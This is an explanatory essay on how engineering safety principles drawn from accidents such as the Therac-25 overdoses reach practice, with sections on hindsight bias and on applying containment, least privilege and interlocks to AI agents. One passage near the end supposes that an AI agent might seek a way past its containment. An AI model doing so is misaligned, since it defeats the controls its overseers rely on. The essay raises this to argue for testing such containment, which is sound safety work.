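# How safety principles from past failures are adopted into engineering practice

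## The steps from an accident to a safer design

A safety principle is a general rule for designing or operating a system, such as "no single failure may cause harm". It is meant to prevent a class of accidents, whereas a repair, such as replacing the valve on one pump, is meant to prevent the repeat of a single accident. Engineers inherit a large number of these principles, many of them from particular disasters. *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (Leveson, 2006), a set of lecture notes for an MIT course, opens with the point that standards and codes of practice contain lessons from the past. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) lists 24 principles from the literature and sorts them into four groups: inherently safe design (remove the hazard), safety reserves (build in spare strength), safe fail (break harmlessly) and procedural safeguards (rules for the people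 who run the system).

Hardly anyone in engineering disputes the safety principles drawn from past failures in general terms, but an industry can agree on a principle almost unanimously and still run machines that lack it. Accident investigators, psychologists, sociologists, economists and lawyers are needed as much as engineers to explain how principles get from accident reports into working equipment, and at which step they are lost.

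### Five principles and their dangers

Five principles come up again and again, in old industries and in new ones.

- An interlock is a device that physically prevents a dangerous action unless a safe condition holds. The danger is that someone acts at the wrong moment or in the wrong order, for instance by walking up to an industrial robot that is still moving.
- Independent redundancy means that a second component can do the job if the first one fails, and that the two do not share a weakness. The danger is that one broken part is enough to hurt someone.
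- Fail-safe design means that a system drops into a harmless state when something in it breaks. The danger is that the breakdown itself leaves the machine running with nobody in control. On a train with air brakes, pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst line stops the train.
- Least privilege means giving each program or user only the access that the task needs. The danger is that one mistake, or one stolen password, opens the whole system.
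- Containment means running a system so that it cannot affect anything outside a set boundary. The danger is that a failure nobody foresaw spreads to people or equipment beyond it.

Containment has a long history in software as well as in reactor buildings. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder used "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program work with data while preventing it from releasing that data.

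All five are harder to build than to state. Two identical pumps on one power supply are not independent, because a power cut stops both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Software has the same problem. Leveson notes that when separate teams wrote several versions of a program and let the versions vote on the answer, the versions shared many faults. She also warns that it is very hard to keep a hazard isolated from people over time. Passive safeguards, which protect by simply being there, are more dependable than active ones, which must first detect the danger, but they leave the designer less freedom. The usefulness, speed or performance that a product gives up to follow a safety principle is its capability cost, which a company does not incur by merely agreeing with the principle.

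### Seven steps

Between an accident and a safer machine lie several separate pieces of work, usually by different people with different employers.

| Step | Who acts | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Operators, victims or witnesses, who report it | A dated record of the event and the harm |
| Finding | Investigators from a public board, a regulator or the firm itself | A report that names causes and supports each one |
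| Principle | Investigators, researchers, standards committees | A written rule that covers more than the machine that failed |
| Endorsement | Executives, industry bodies, governments | A public or formal statement of acceptance |
| Requirement | Regulators, standards bodies, customers, chief engineers | A text with a named duty-holder and a test that someone else can run |
| Implementation | Designers, manufacturers, installers | Inspection of systems in use |
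| Upkeep | Maintenance crews, auditors, whoever approves changes | Repeated tests, years later and after every redesign |

An endorsement is an organisation's public or formal statement that it accepts a principle, and it need not oblige anyone in particular to act. A requirement restates the principle so that someone must meet it and someone else can check it. Implementation means the principle is present and working in systems that people use, so a successful prototype does not count.

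Suppose a robot strikes a technician inside its cage. Investigators find that the cage's gate opened while the motors had power. The danger now looks obvious because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable than it was because one knows it happened. Somebody still has to draw the general principle that no one should be able to reach a powered machine, and the manufacturer's directors endorse it. An engineer then turns the principle into a requirement that opening the gate must cut motor power within half a second, which an inspector can test on every machine before delivery. Fitters install a switch to do this. Two years later, a maintenance crew tapes the switch down because restarting the line takes twenty minutes. This removes the protection, although all the documents are still in order.

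Sociologists call this kind of lasting gap between stated policy and daily practice "decoupling". The example is invented, but its weak points are familiar. Leveson tells designers that people are less likely to bypass a protection system if they can restart the machine quickly and easily. She adds that physical interlocks may disappear when computers are introduced, because programmers may not understand the devices their code replaces.

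Accident findings often don't specify a design requirement. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's design let a driver disengage from driving for long periods, and that the system could not identify the crossing truck. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, observes that this finding does not directly specify which safety constraints were missing. He suggests ensuring that the vision system can detect a predictable event such as a crossing truck, or restricting its use to situations in which its errors cannot create a hazard. Either would be a start on a requirement. Restricting its use would probably remove much of what buyers paid for, which gives a manufacturer a reason to interpret the finding narrowly.

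According to OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the European Union's workplace-safety agency, the literature on learning from incidents describes incident analysis, an early step, more often than any other. Some writers have also called for attention to the follow-up. *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents* (Drupsteen, 2014) includes a study of the critical steps from reporting an incident to preventing accidents.

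### How wide agreement can change so little

Seven steps have six transitions between them. Take 1,000 lessons and let 80% pass each transition. Investigators establish 800 as findings; 640 become principles; 512 win endorsement; 410 become requirements; 328 reach working systems; and 262 are still in force years later. In one line,

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26,$$

or about 26%. The 80% is an illustration, not a measurement. What it illustrates is that an observer at any single transition sees a process that works four times out of five, while three quarters of the lessons disappear. Persuading more people to agree helps less than one might expect. If organisations endorsed every principle that came before them, and the other five transitions stayed at 80%, the share that reached the end would rise only to 33%.

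Researchers in medicine have measured a similar sequence of steps. *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines* (Mickan, Burls and Glasziou, 2011) reviewed 11 studies of how physicians responded to 29 recommendations. It used a four-step model in which a physician must be aware of a guideline, agree with it, adopt it and then adhere to it. Fewer physicians reached each successive step, and median adherence was 34%. The largest drop was between adoption and adherence for recommendations on drugs, and between awareness and agreement for recommendations on medical management. Raising awareness would do little for the drug recommendations, because most physicians already knew about them.

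The pattern of loss is useful here, but the 34% figure does not carry over to machines. A physician has to follow a guideline again with each patient, whereas a manufacturer that builds an interlock into a product does so once for all customers.

The practice of multiplying the probabilities of successive steps comes from political science. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied an economic-development programme in Oakland, California, that almost everyone supported but that produced almost nothing. They described implementation as the ability to forge the later links in a causal chain (quoted in Brynard, 2005) and compared the process to a product of probabilities. Bowen (1982) extended the mathematics and was much more hopeful, because people who want a programme to succeed keep trying at each obstacle, combine several approvals into one, and build bandwagons. Persistence alone makes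 a large difference to the illustration. If each transition allows a second attempt with the same 80% chance, 96% of lessons pass it, and 78% reach the end.

The steps also depend on each other, although the simple calculation assumes they don't. A lesson that is inexpensive to apply and has a powerful backer tends to pass every step, and if the same fifth of lessons failed at each one, 80% would survive the whole chain. But passing one step can also make a later one harder, because a principle vague enough for everyone to endorse is difficult to turn into a requirement. So the 26% figure is not a forecast, and the real share could be higher or lower.

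### The reasonable-care test

Some lessons should not be put into practice, because the precaution would cost more than the harm it prevents. The best-known rule for identifying them comes from Learned Hand, a US appeals judge, in a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller punctured the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous evening, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank.

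Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits the precaution is liable if

$$B < P \times L.$$

If an interlock on the robot's gate costs \$3,000 over the life of the machine, and without one there is a 1 in 100 chance of an injury that costs \$1 million, then P × L is \$10,000. That exceeds \$3,000, so under the test the manufacturer must fit the interlock. (This assumes that the interlock removes the whole risk. If it prevented nine injuries in ten, the figure to compare would be \$9,000.) If the chance of injury is instead 1 in 1,000, P × L falls to \$1,000, and the manufacturer may leave the interlock out. Changing only the estimate of P reverses the result, which is why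 so many disputes over precautions are about probability.

In Hand's formula, the probability of an accident (P) rises when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, so leaving a barge unattended may be careless on one day and acceptable on another. The burden of precautions (B) includes more than wages, because the bargee had to go ashore sometimes. Hand wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the attendant had an excuse. It did not decide whether someone had to be aboard at night.

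The test is weakest where P is a guess. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysts calculate that lifeboats would cost more than \$1 billion for each life saved, and recommend leaving them out. Hansson thinks a good engineer should reject this advice, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. Four of the *Titanic*'s sixteen watertight compartments could flood without danger, and the ship carried lifeboats for about half the people on board.

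Suppose the analysts put the chance of sinking at 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious error, in which case the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times what they calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. One could put this corrected P back into Hand's formula, but Hansson would not be satisfied, because the 1 in 1,000 is itself a guess and he doubts that a calculation can properly account for errors in itself. He would keep the extra barrier. The formula seems adequate for robot gates, where factories have long injury records, but for a technology without such records it can give a precise answer before anyone knows how to frame the question.

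### Artificial intelligence as a live case

Much of artificial intelligence (AI) is in that position, and its developers are working through these steps now. In 2022 Dobbe found that neither research on AI systems nor policy proposals had incorporated the lessons of system safety. Since then, leading developers have publicly endorsed principles from older fields, including containment and least privilege. Researchers disagree about whether those fields are the right model. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) cite several authors who treat AI safety as continuous with safety engineering, but object to defining the field that way because it would exclude theoretical work and governance proposals. Their objection is compatible with the narrower claim that particular engineering lessons apply to AI.

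Those lessons apply most directly to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. A program that only writes text can do harm if someone acts on the text, but an agent with a command line can delete files itself, so it matters a good deal which files it can reach. An agent's developer may write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long prepared safety cases for regulators.

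A safety argument applies only while the system and its stated use stay the same. Leveson tells engineers to repeat the safety analysis for every change to a design. An aircraft type may fly for decades, with changes that its makers can review one by one. AI developers change their products within months, so the people who maintain a product may still be checking a safeguard on one version when their colleagues release the next.

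## How an investigation turns an accident into a principle

Investigators reconstruct an accident from whatever evidence survives: damaged parts, instrument records, witnesses' memories, and documents on the machine's design and operation. They then decide which earlier events count as causes, and recommend changes. The reconstruction rests mostly on evidence, but choosing the causes also takes judgement, because every cause has causes of its own and an investigator has to stop somewhere.

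### Where investigators stop

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, observed that investigators tend to stop at a cause they know how to fix. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), found that most investigators of recent aerospace accidents involving software stopped once they had someone to blame, usually the operators, and never established why the operators had made their errors. No chain of causes has a well-defined beginning, so in her view the "root cause" depends on the analyst's rule for where to stop.

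Stopping at a fixable cause is sensible up to a point, but the easiest thing to fix may have had little to do with the accident. Before the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, a maintenance worker left out a disk while washing pipes. Managers had by then shut off the refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut the workforce, and a similar leak had occurred the year before. An investigator who stopped at the missing disk would have written a rule about disks, but Leveson thinks something else would have set off the disaster even if the worker had remembered the disk.

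Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel studied investigation manuals and found that the causes investigators identify also depend on their accident model, meaning their assumptions about how accidents happen. An investigator who thinks of accidents as chains of failures will look for a broken part or a human error, and will probably not ask about budgets.

The 1995 American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, shows how much choice investigators have in explaining an accident. The pilot asked to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer matched this to a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between the request and the typing error. For instance, the captain skipped the normal check with the other pilot, the approach chart used "R" for Rozo but the computer required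 all four letters, the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate codes, and no worldwide standard governed navigation databases. Each explanation is logically sufficient, and each implies that somebody different should change something. Leveson wants investigators to keep all seven, though such a long list also lets each organisation wait for the others to act.

### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger led to a presidential commission, but Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits and from US and Canadian government files.

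The machine produced two kinds of beam. For shallow tumours it emitted electrons at a low current, and magnets spread them over the treatment area. For deeper tumours it used an electron beam with about 100 times the current, which struck a target to make X-rays. A filter then evened out the X-ray beam and greatly weakened it. A rotating turntable carried the equipment for both. If the high-current beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, nothing reduced it to a safe level before it reached the patient.

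The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had developed its earlier models with a French partner by adding a computer to machines that already worked without one. The Therac-20 kept its mechanical interlocks and independent protective circuits. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the outset and decided not to duplicate all of that hardware. Leveson and Turner describe this as an increasingly common choice among companies that thought hardware backups were not worth the expense, or that trusted software more than hardware. One programmer wrote the Therac-25's code, reusing parts of older programs. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

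The first known overdose occurred in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The patient told the technician the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated that she had received 15,000 to 20,000 rads, then the unit for absorbed radiation; a typical treatment was about 200. Still asked AECL whether the machine could emit electrons without spreading them. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not. The company had no procedure for following up a report like his.

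In July, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The machine stopped so often that operators normally just pressed the key to proceed, and this operator did so four times. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they suspected one of three small switches that reported the turntable's position to the computer. They found that a single bad signal could give the computer the wrong position, and they changed the design to tolerate one, although nobody had shown that this flaw had injured the patient.

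AECL told hospitals that the change had improved safety by at least "five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. A little algebra shows how much this assumed. If bad switches cause a share *f* of all overdoses, then even a perfect repair of the switches reduces the total risk by a factor of only

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

If the switches cause half of the overdoses, fixing them cuts the risk by a factor of 2; if they cause 90%, by a factor of 10. For the risk to fall by a factor of 100,000, the switches would have to cause at least 99,999 of every 100,000 overdoses. AECL could not have known that, and it admitted in its report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause. Leveson and Turner object that such calculations leave out whatever is hard to quantify, in this case the software.

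Other people had already proposed fixes that went beyond the switch. In September 1985 a consultant hired by the clinic's parent foundation recommended a device, separate from the computer, to verify the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer did so in January. AECL did not install one. The regulator also wanted certain faults to end the treatment, so that operators could not continue by pressing a key. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three.

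In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment on a machine that AECL had already modified. Hospital staff x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Their physicist later wrote that they did not suspect the machine, partly because AECL had told them the modifications improved its safety by five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner quote AECL's reply to the hospital, which ruled out an overdose and said there had apparently been no similar cases.

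Two men in Tyler, Texas, died after overdoses in March and April 1986. Both times the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". After the first accident, AECL's engineers spent a day trying to reproduce the message and failed. They suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm found none, and the hospital resumed treatment. The second overdose came four days later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the message at will. It appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly.

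Several parts of the program ran at once and could set up the machine inconsistently. If the operator changed the mode after the program had registered data entry as complete, one part moved the turntable into position for electrons while another kept the settings it had already loaded for X-rays. Leveson and Turner found no sign of a check that compared the turntable's position with those settings. AECL's first remedy was to tell hospitals to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open.

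The most informative evidence came from a Therac-20 that had hurt nobody. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, heard about the Tyler accidents and wondered whether his centre's Therac-20 could fail in the same way. He had noticed that its fuses blew whenever a new class of students began to use it. Borger established that the students were triggering the same bug by editing prescriptions in odd ways. The Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug blew fuses without harming patients.

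A different bug caused the last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987. The program checked the turntable only when a flag variable was not zero. The code added 1 to the flag on each pass instead of setting it to a fixed number. Because a one-byte variable cannot hold a number above 255, the flag returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command during one of those passes. A patient who should have received 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000, and he died in April. An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the accident, but AECL had still not installed them nine months later.

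AECL again proposed a simple software repair, but the FDA no longer trusted such repairs. One of its directors wrote, in a memo that Leveson and Turner reproduce, that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. The FDA demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable and asked AECL to advise hospitals against routine use in the meantime. The final plan of July 1987 included a circuit, independent of the software, that would cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. It also included the position device that the Hamilton consultant had recommended nearly two years earlier.

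### Three levels of lesson

Each of the responses belongs to one of three levels, and they differ in how much they can prevent.

| Level | Lesson from the Therac-25 | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Make the switches tolerate a fault; correct the editing bug | A repeat of the same failure. Four more overdoses followed the switch repair |
| Design | Fit hardware that stops a dangerous beam whatever the software does | Overdoses from any bug, including bugs that nobody has found |
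| Organisation | Log and investigate every suspected accident, and tell all users | Later overdoses of any kind, if someone acts on the first report |

The best-known principle concerns design. Leveson and Turner conclude that software should not have sole responsibility for safety, and that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe. They advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control.

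Two comparisons support this principle. Different bugs injured patients at Tyler and Yakima, which suggests that fixing bugs one at a time would not have been enough. And the same bug that killed people on the Therac-25 only blew fuses on the Therac-20, which still had the interlocks. However, nobody can now establish which errors, if any, caused the first three overdoses.

The principle is also general enough to apply to other machines and specific enough to act on. A rule about turntable switches would have helped only the owners of one machine. Blaming "software error" would have been too broad because, as Leveson and Turner point out, it leaves engineers to choose between perfect software, which is impossible, and no software at all. Engineers can test whether a machine follows Leveson and Turner's principle by feeding its computer false signals and checking whether the beam still shuts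 off.

### How a lesson fails to travel

At first, the Therac-25 clinics did not know about each other's accidents, so they could hardly learn from them. The Tyler physicist said that eight months after the Hamilton accident, AECL's staff told him they knew of no overexposures. US rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. Leveson and Turner cite government auditors who found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Users learned most of what they knew through personal contacts until they formed a group and began to meet. At the first meeting, they discussed an interlock that the Vancouver clinic had added to its machine. AECL considered it redundant, but the users disagreed.

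*Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of European guidelines from ESReDA, covers how lessons can get lost inside an organisation, between organisations, or on the way into regulations and standards. Better reporting helps with some of this, but not when people hear about an accident and decide that it has nothing to do with them.

In *Distancing Through Differencing*, Cook and Woods examine this reaction in a generally well-run organisation. A chemical fire broke out during maintenance in the clean room of a large factory, and automatic systems put it out. People who reviewed the incident focused on real and imagined differences between their own circumstances and those where it happened, such as different people, a different site or a different organisation. A reviewer who finds enough differences can conclude that there is nothing to learn. The habit is hard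 to correct because it looks like careful analysis and because no two accidents are exactly alike.

Borger could easily have reasoned this way, because his machine was an older model with a different safety design and his patients were unharmed. Instead he looked for what the two machines had in common, and found the bug. He also found that one difference, the protective circuits, had kept his patients safe. Pointing out differences isn't wrong, provided that someone tests whether they would have stopped the accident.

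A general principle is harder for other industries to dismiss, since the maker of an aircraft or a power plant cannot claim that a rule about software applies only to radiation machines. But companies may still not follow the rule. Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* (2017), thirty years after the accidents, that software often controlled the hardware backups that companies still used.

### Whether the older methods apply to AI

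The Therac-25's programmer wrote the code that determined its behaviour line by line, and made some errors. Developers of modern AI instead train a model on large amounts of data, which produces its behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether safety engineering still applies to systems built this way.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of risks by 96 experts. Its main criticism is that people confuse reliability with safety. A reliable component does what its designers intended, whereas a safe system does not hurt people. A face-recognition model can work perfectly and still be used to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but airlines use them safely because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that nobody can call an AI model safe on its own, just as Leveson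 and Turner could not call a piece of software safe without knowing what machine it would control.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Press coverage concentrated on the software's failure to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but US investigators also considered the conduct of the test driver and the company. The driver had been looking at a phone, and Uber's managers could review drivers' behaviour but rarely did. The investigators attributed the crash to an inadequate safety culture, a lesson about the organisation as a whole. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compare this case with the Tesla crash of 2016 and IBM's Watson, a cancer adviser on which a Houston hospital spent \$62 million over five years. Watson's makers could not get patient records, so they relied on guidelines and published studies, and physicians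 never trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe conclude that such failures owe less to technical malfunction than to engineering practice and to how people interact with the system.

Their cases are convincing, but they involve a car and a cancer adviser, which each have one job, so an investigator can say what the system should have done. The objection to the older methods is strongest for general-purpose models. According to Dobbe's summary, the International AI Safety Report singles out these models' unusually broad uses, their developers' poor understanding of how they work, and their growing autonomy. These features undermine assumptions behind standard methods. A hazard analysis requires a stated use. A fault tree, which traces an accident back through every combination of failures that could produce it, requires a list of the ways each component can fail. A tester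 needs a specification to compare the results with, but nobody can write down in advance the right response to every request.

This objection has some historical support. High-pressure steam engines often exploded in the first half of the nineteenth century. Leveson recounts that engineers' attempts to add safety devices failed because the engineers did not fully understand what happened inside a boiler. Accident rates fell quickly only after they gained that understanding.

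Dobbe accepts much of the objection. He calls generative AI the extreme case of the "curse of flexibility", Leveson's idea that because software has no physical limits, designers keep adding to it until nobody understands it. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that safety-critical work may need simpler models. Both sides therefore agree that nobody can fully specify these systems, but disagree about whether engineers can work around that or should restrict what the systems do.

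The FDA could not get a proper specification for the Therac-25's software, and one reviewer complained of an apparent lack of any documentation for one. The agency could still demand an interlock, because measuring a turntable's position or a pulse of radiation requires no knowledge of the code. This suggests that a principle transfers easily to AI if engineers can apply it without predicting what the model will do.

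Least privilege and containment pass this test, because a working permission system or barrier limits an AI agent regardless of what it learned in training. Interlocks also pass, but only for distinct, recognisable actions, such as making a payment or opening a valve. Audit trails and the follow-up of incident reports, both of which AECL lacked, should carry over to AI agents with little change.

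Interlocks are much harder to apply to what a model writes, since no instrument measures the harm in a paragraph. Even the Therac-25's radiation sensors indicated a low dose during an overdose, because the overdose saturated them. Redundancy is also hard to apply, because two copies of a model share its faults and extra safeguards add their own. When NASA flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, Leveson reports, every software problem in the flight tests came from the system that managed the redundancy. Fail-safe design requires a harmless state to return to. A radiation machine can switch off its beam, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse condition than if it had finished.

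An agent pursuing a task might also look for a way past its containment, a difficulty that AECL's engineers never faced with the turntable interlock. The agent's developers therefore have to test the containment against deliberate attempts to get past it, as computer-security engineers do, as well as against random faults.

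## Why a safety principle looks obvious after the accident

Anyone who reads about the Therac-25 today knows that it killed people, which AECL's engineers did not know when they left out the interlocks. This knowledge makes it hard to judge the decision as it looked to them. Psychologists have studied this difficulty since the 1970s, mostly by giving students short written stories. It matters for adoption because people who think a principle was always obvious may punish whoever missed it or assume that everyone will now follow it, and neither response adds a safeguard to a machine.

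### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Suppose the maker of the robot in the earlier example leaves out the gate interlock because its engineers put the chance of an injury at 1 in 1,000, and the robot then injures a technician. One reviewer believes the engineers should have seen that the chance was more like 1 in 20. Hindsight bias has made this reviewer overestimate the probability, which is P in Hand's reasonable-care test. Another reviewer accepts the figure of 1 in 1,000 but still calls the decision bad because the technician was hurt. This is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result rather than by what people knew when they made it.

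Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, reviewed a field that had already produced more than 800 papers. They divide the bias into three parts:

- False memory of one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"). An engineer who once thought a leak unlikely remembers having worried about it. A written record of the forecast will expose the error.
- Inevitability ("it had to happen"), a belief about the world.
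- Foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"), a belief about one's own powers of prediction. Blame depends mostly on this part, because it seems unfair to blame someone for missing what nobody could have seen.

Von der Beck's doctoral dissertation, *I knew it all along* (2018), illustrates the difference with a car crash on an icy road. Someone who hears of the crash may feel that it was bound to happen in such conditions, or that they personally would have known not to drive. A person who is sure they would have known better may then conclude that they will never have a crash like that. This is probably one source of the distancing that Cook and Woods saw after the chemical fire.

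The parts of hindsight bias do not always occur together. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their forecasts as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less inevitable and less foreseeable than they had beforehand. A memory experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether people will blame an engineer for failing to foresee an accident.

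The classic experiment on outcome bias, reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), involved only 20 students. They read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate, and the students rated that decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of medical cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 on average. Each student rated both versions of every case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

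Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure, a large effect for a psychology experiment. Even those who said that the outcome should not be taken into account rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success.

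### How an outcome changes an estimate

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that began research on hindsight. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of a British campaign that started in 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave, and the mountains suited their raids, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains. The students then estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group read only the account. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence that presented a different one of the endings as fact, so three of these groups received a false ending.

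| Ending | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate from students who read that this ending occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff found the same pattern with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students who believed the event had happened gave a higher estimate of its probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Only 2.1% of them gave it a probability of 100%. Fischhoff called the tendency to give higher estimates "creeping determinism".

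Fischhoff also had a second class read the account of the war and rate how relevant each fact had been to the ending, on a seven-point scale. The fact that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses was rated 5.78 by students who believed that the British had won and 4.11 by those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on warnings: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." An investigator reading a factory's maintenance log is in a similar position to these students, because knowing which part failed makes the entries about that part stand out.

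In the next experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students an ending and, unlike before, told them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still overestimated how likely they would have thought that ending was.

Later researchers have repeated this stricter experiment with mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found the bias in a very close replication with 890 people. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists their average effect as 0.60 standard deviations. They also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people, for which FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists an effect of 0.40. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between judgements with and without the ending. Their exploratory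 analysis, which pooled all their comparisons, found a small effect of 0.12. The reported confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37 is oddly lopsided, so one of the three numbers may be wrong. If the lower limit should be −0.13, the interval includes zero.

FORRT lists two failed replications and one successful one. However, the two failures, one by Seda and colleagues and the other by Pinto (2024), may describe the same data, because their titles and results sentences are very similar.

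Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that researchers have found hindsight bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings, and names safety engineering among the fields where it causes practical problems. Fischhoff discovered the bias, so he is not a neutral judge, but quite different experiments support his conclusion. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people later misremembered how confident they had been before a task, and their memories shifted towards how well they had done (an effect of 0.36). It seems safe to say that the bias exists and that its size varies a good deal. For example, a neutral story about a distant war may produce little of it in some populations.

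### Why disasters look especially inevitable

The usual explanation of the bias begins with people's wish to understand events. According to a theory that von der Beck summarises, people who learn of an event search for its causes, mostly find the ones that fit what happened, and give those extra weight, without noticing that the search was one-sided. Roese and Vohs report that the better the story, the greater the bias. A surprising outcome can also increase the bias, provided people find an explanation that removes the surprise. If they find none, there is usually no bias.

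An investigator's report is meant to explain the accident well, so it probably makes the accident look more inevitable to its readers. The effect may start before the report appears. In two of von der Beck's studies, a plausible guess about what had happened produced about as much bias as definite knowledge. People can therefore begin to find an air crash obvious as soon as the press has a theory.

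Looking back from a single accident also hides the times when the same causes did no harm. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people can see that many causes might lead to many different futures, but think much more simply about the past because they start from the one outcome that occurred. If 50 chemical plants postpone maintenance and one of them leaks, investigators will go to that plant and find the postponed maintenance. They may well be right to call it a cause, but managers at all 50 plants had seen maintenance postponed many times without incident.

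Wikipedia keeps the old versions of its articles, so researchers can use it to study hindsight bias outside the laboratory. Von der Beck describes a study in which Oeberst and colleagues compared articles from before and after various events. Most showed no sign of hindsight bias, but articles on disasters did. Unlike the earlier versions, those written after a disaster made it seem likely and foreseeable. Wikipedia requires verifiable sources and a neutral point of view, but an author can obey both rules while citing only sources that point towards what happened. The University of Münster's *Reception and production of scientific information in Wikipedia*, a summary of the research project, reports that biased articles increased readers' existing hindsight bias.

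Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable result in *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*. They surveyed people before and after a state election and had others rate the Wikipedia article as it stood at each time. The individuals showed hindsight bias, but the article did not. The two findings are compatible because an election is not a disaster, and voters expect one of the candidates to win. Later writing experiments fit this explanation, since people wrote more biased texts when they felt a stronger need for an explanation and had more information about causes. Both conditions are typical of a major accident, so hindsight most distorts the events from which engineers draw most of their principles.

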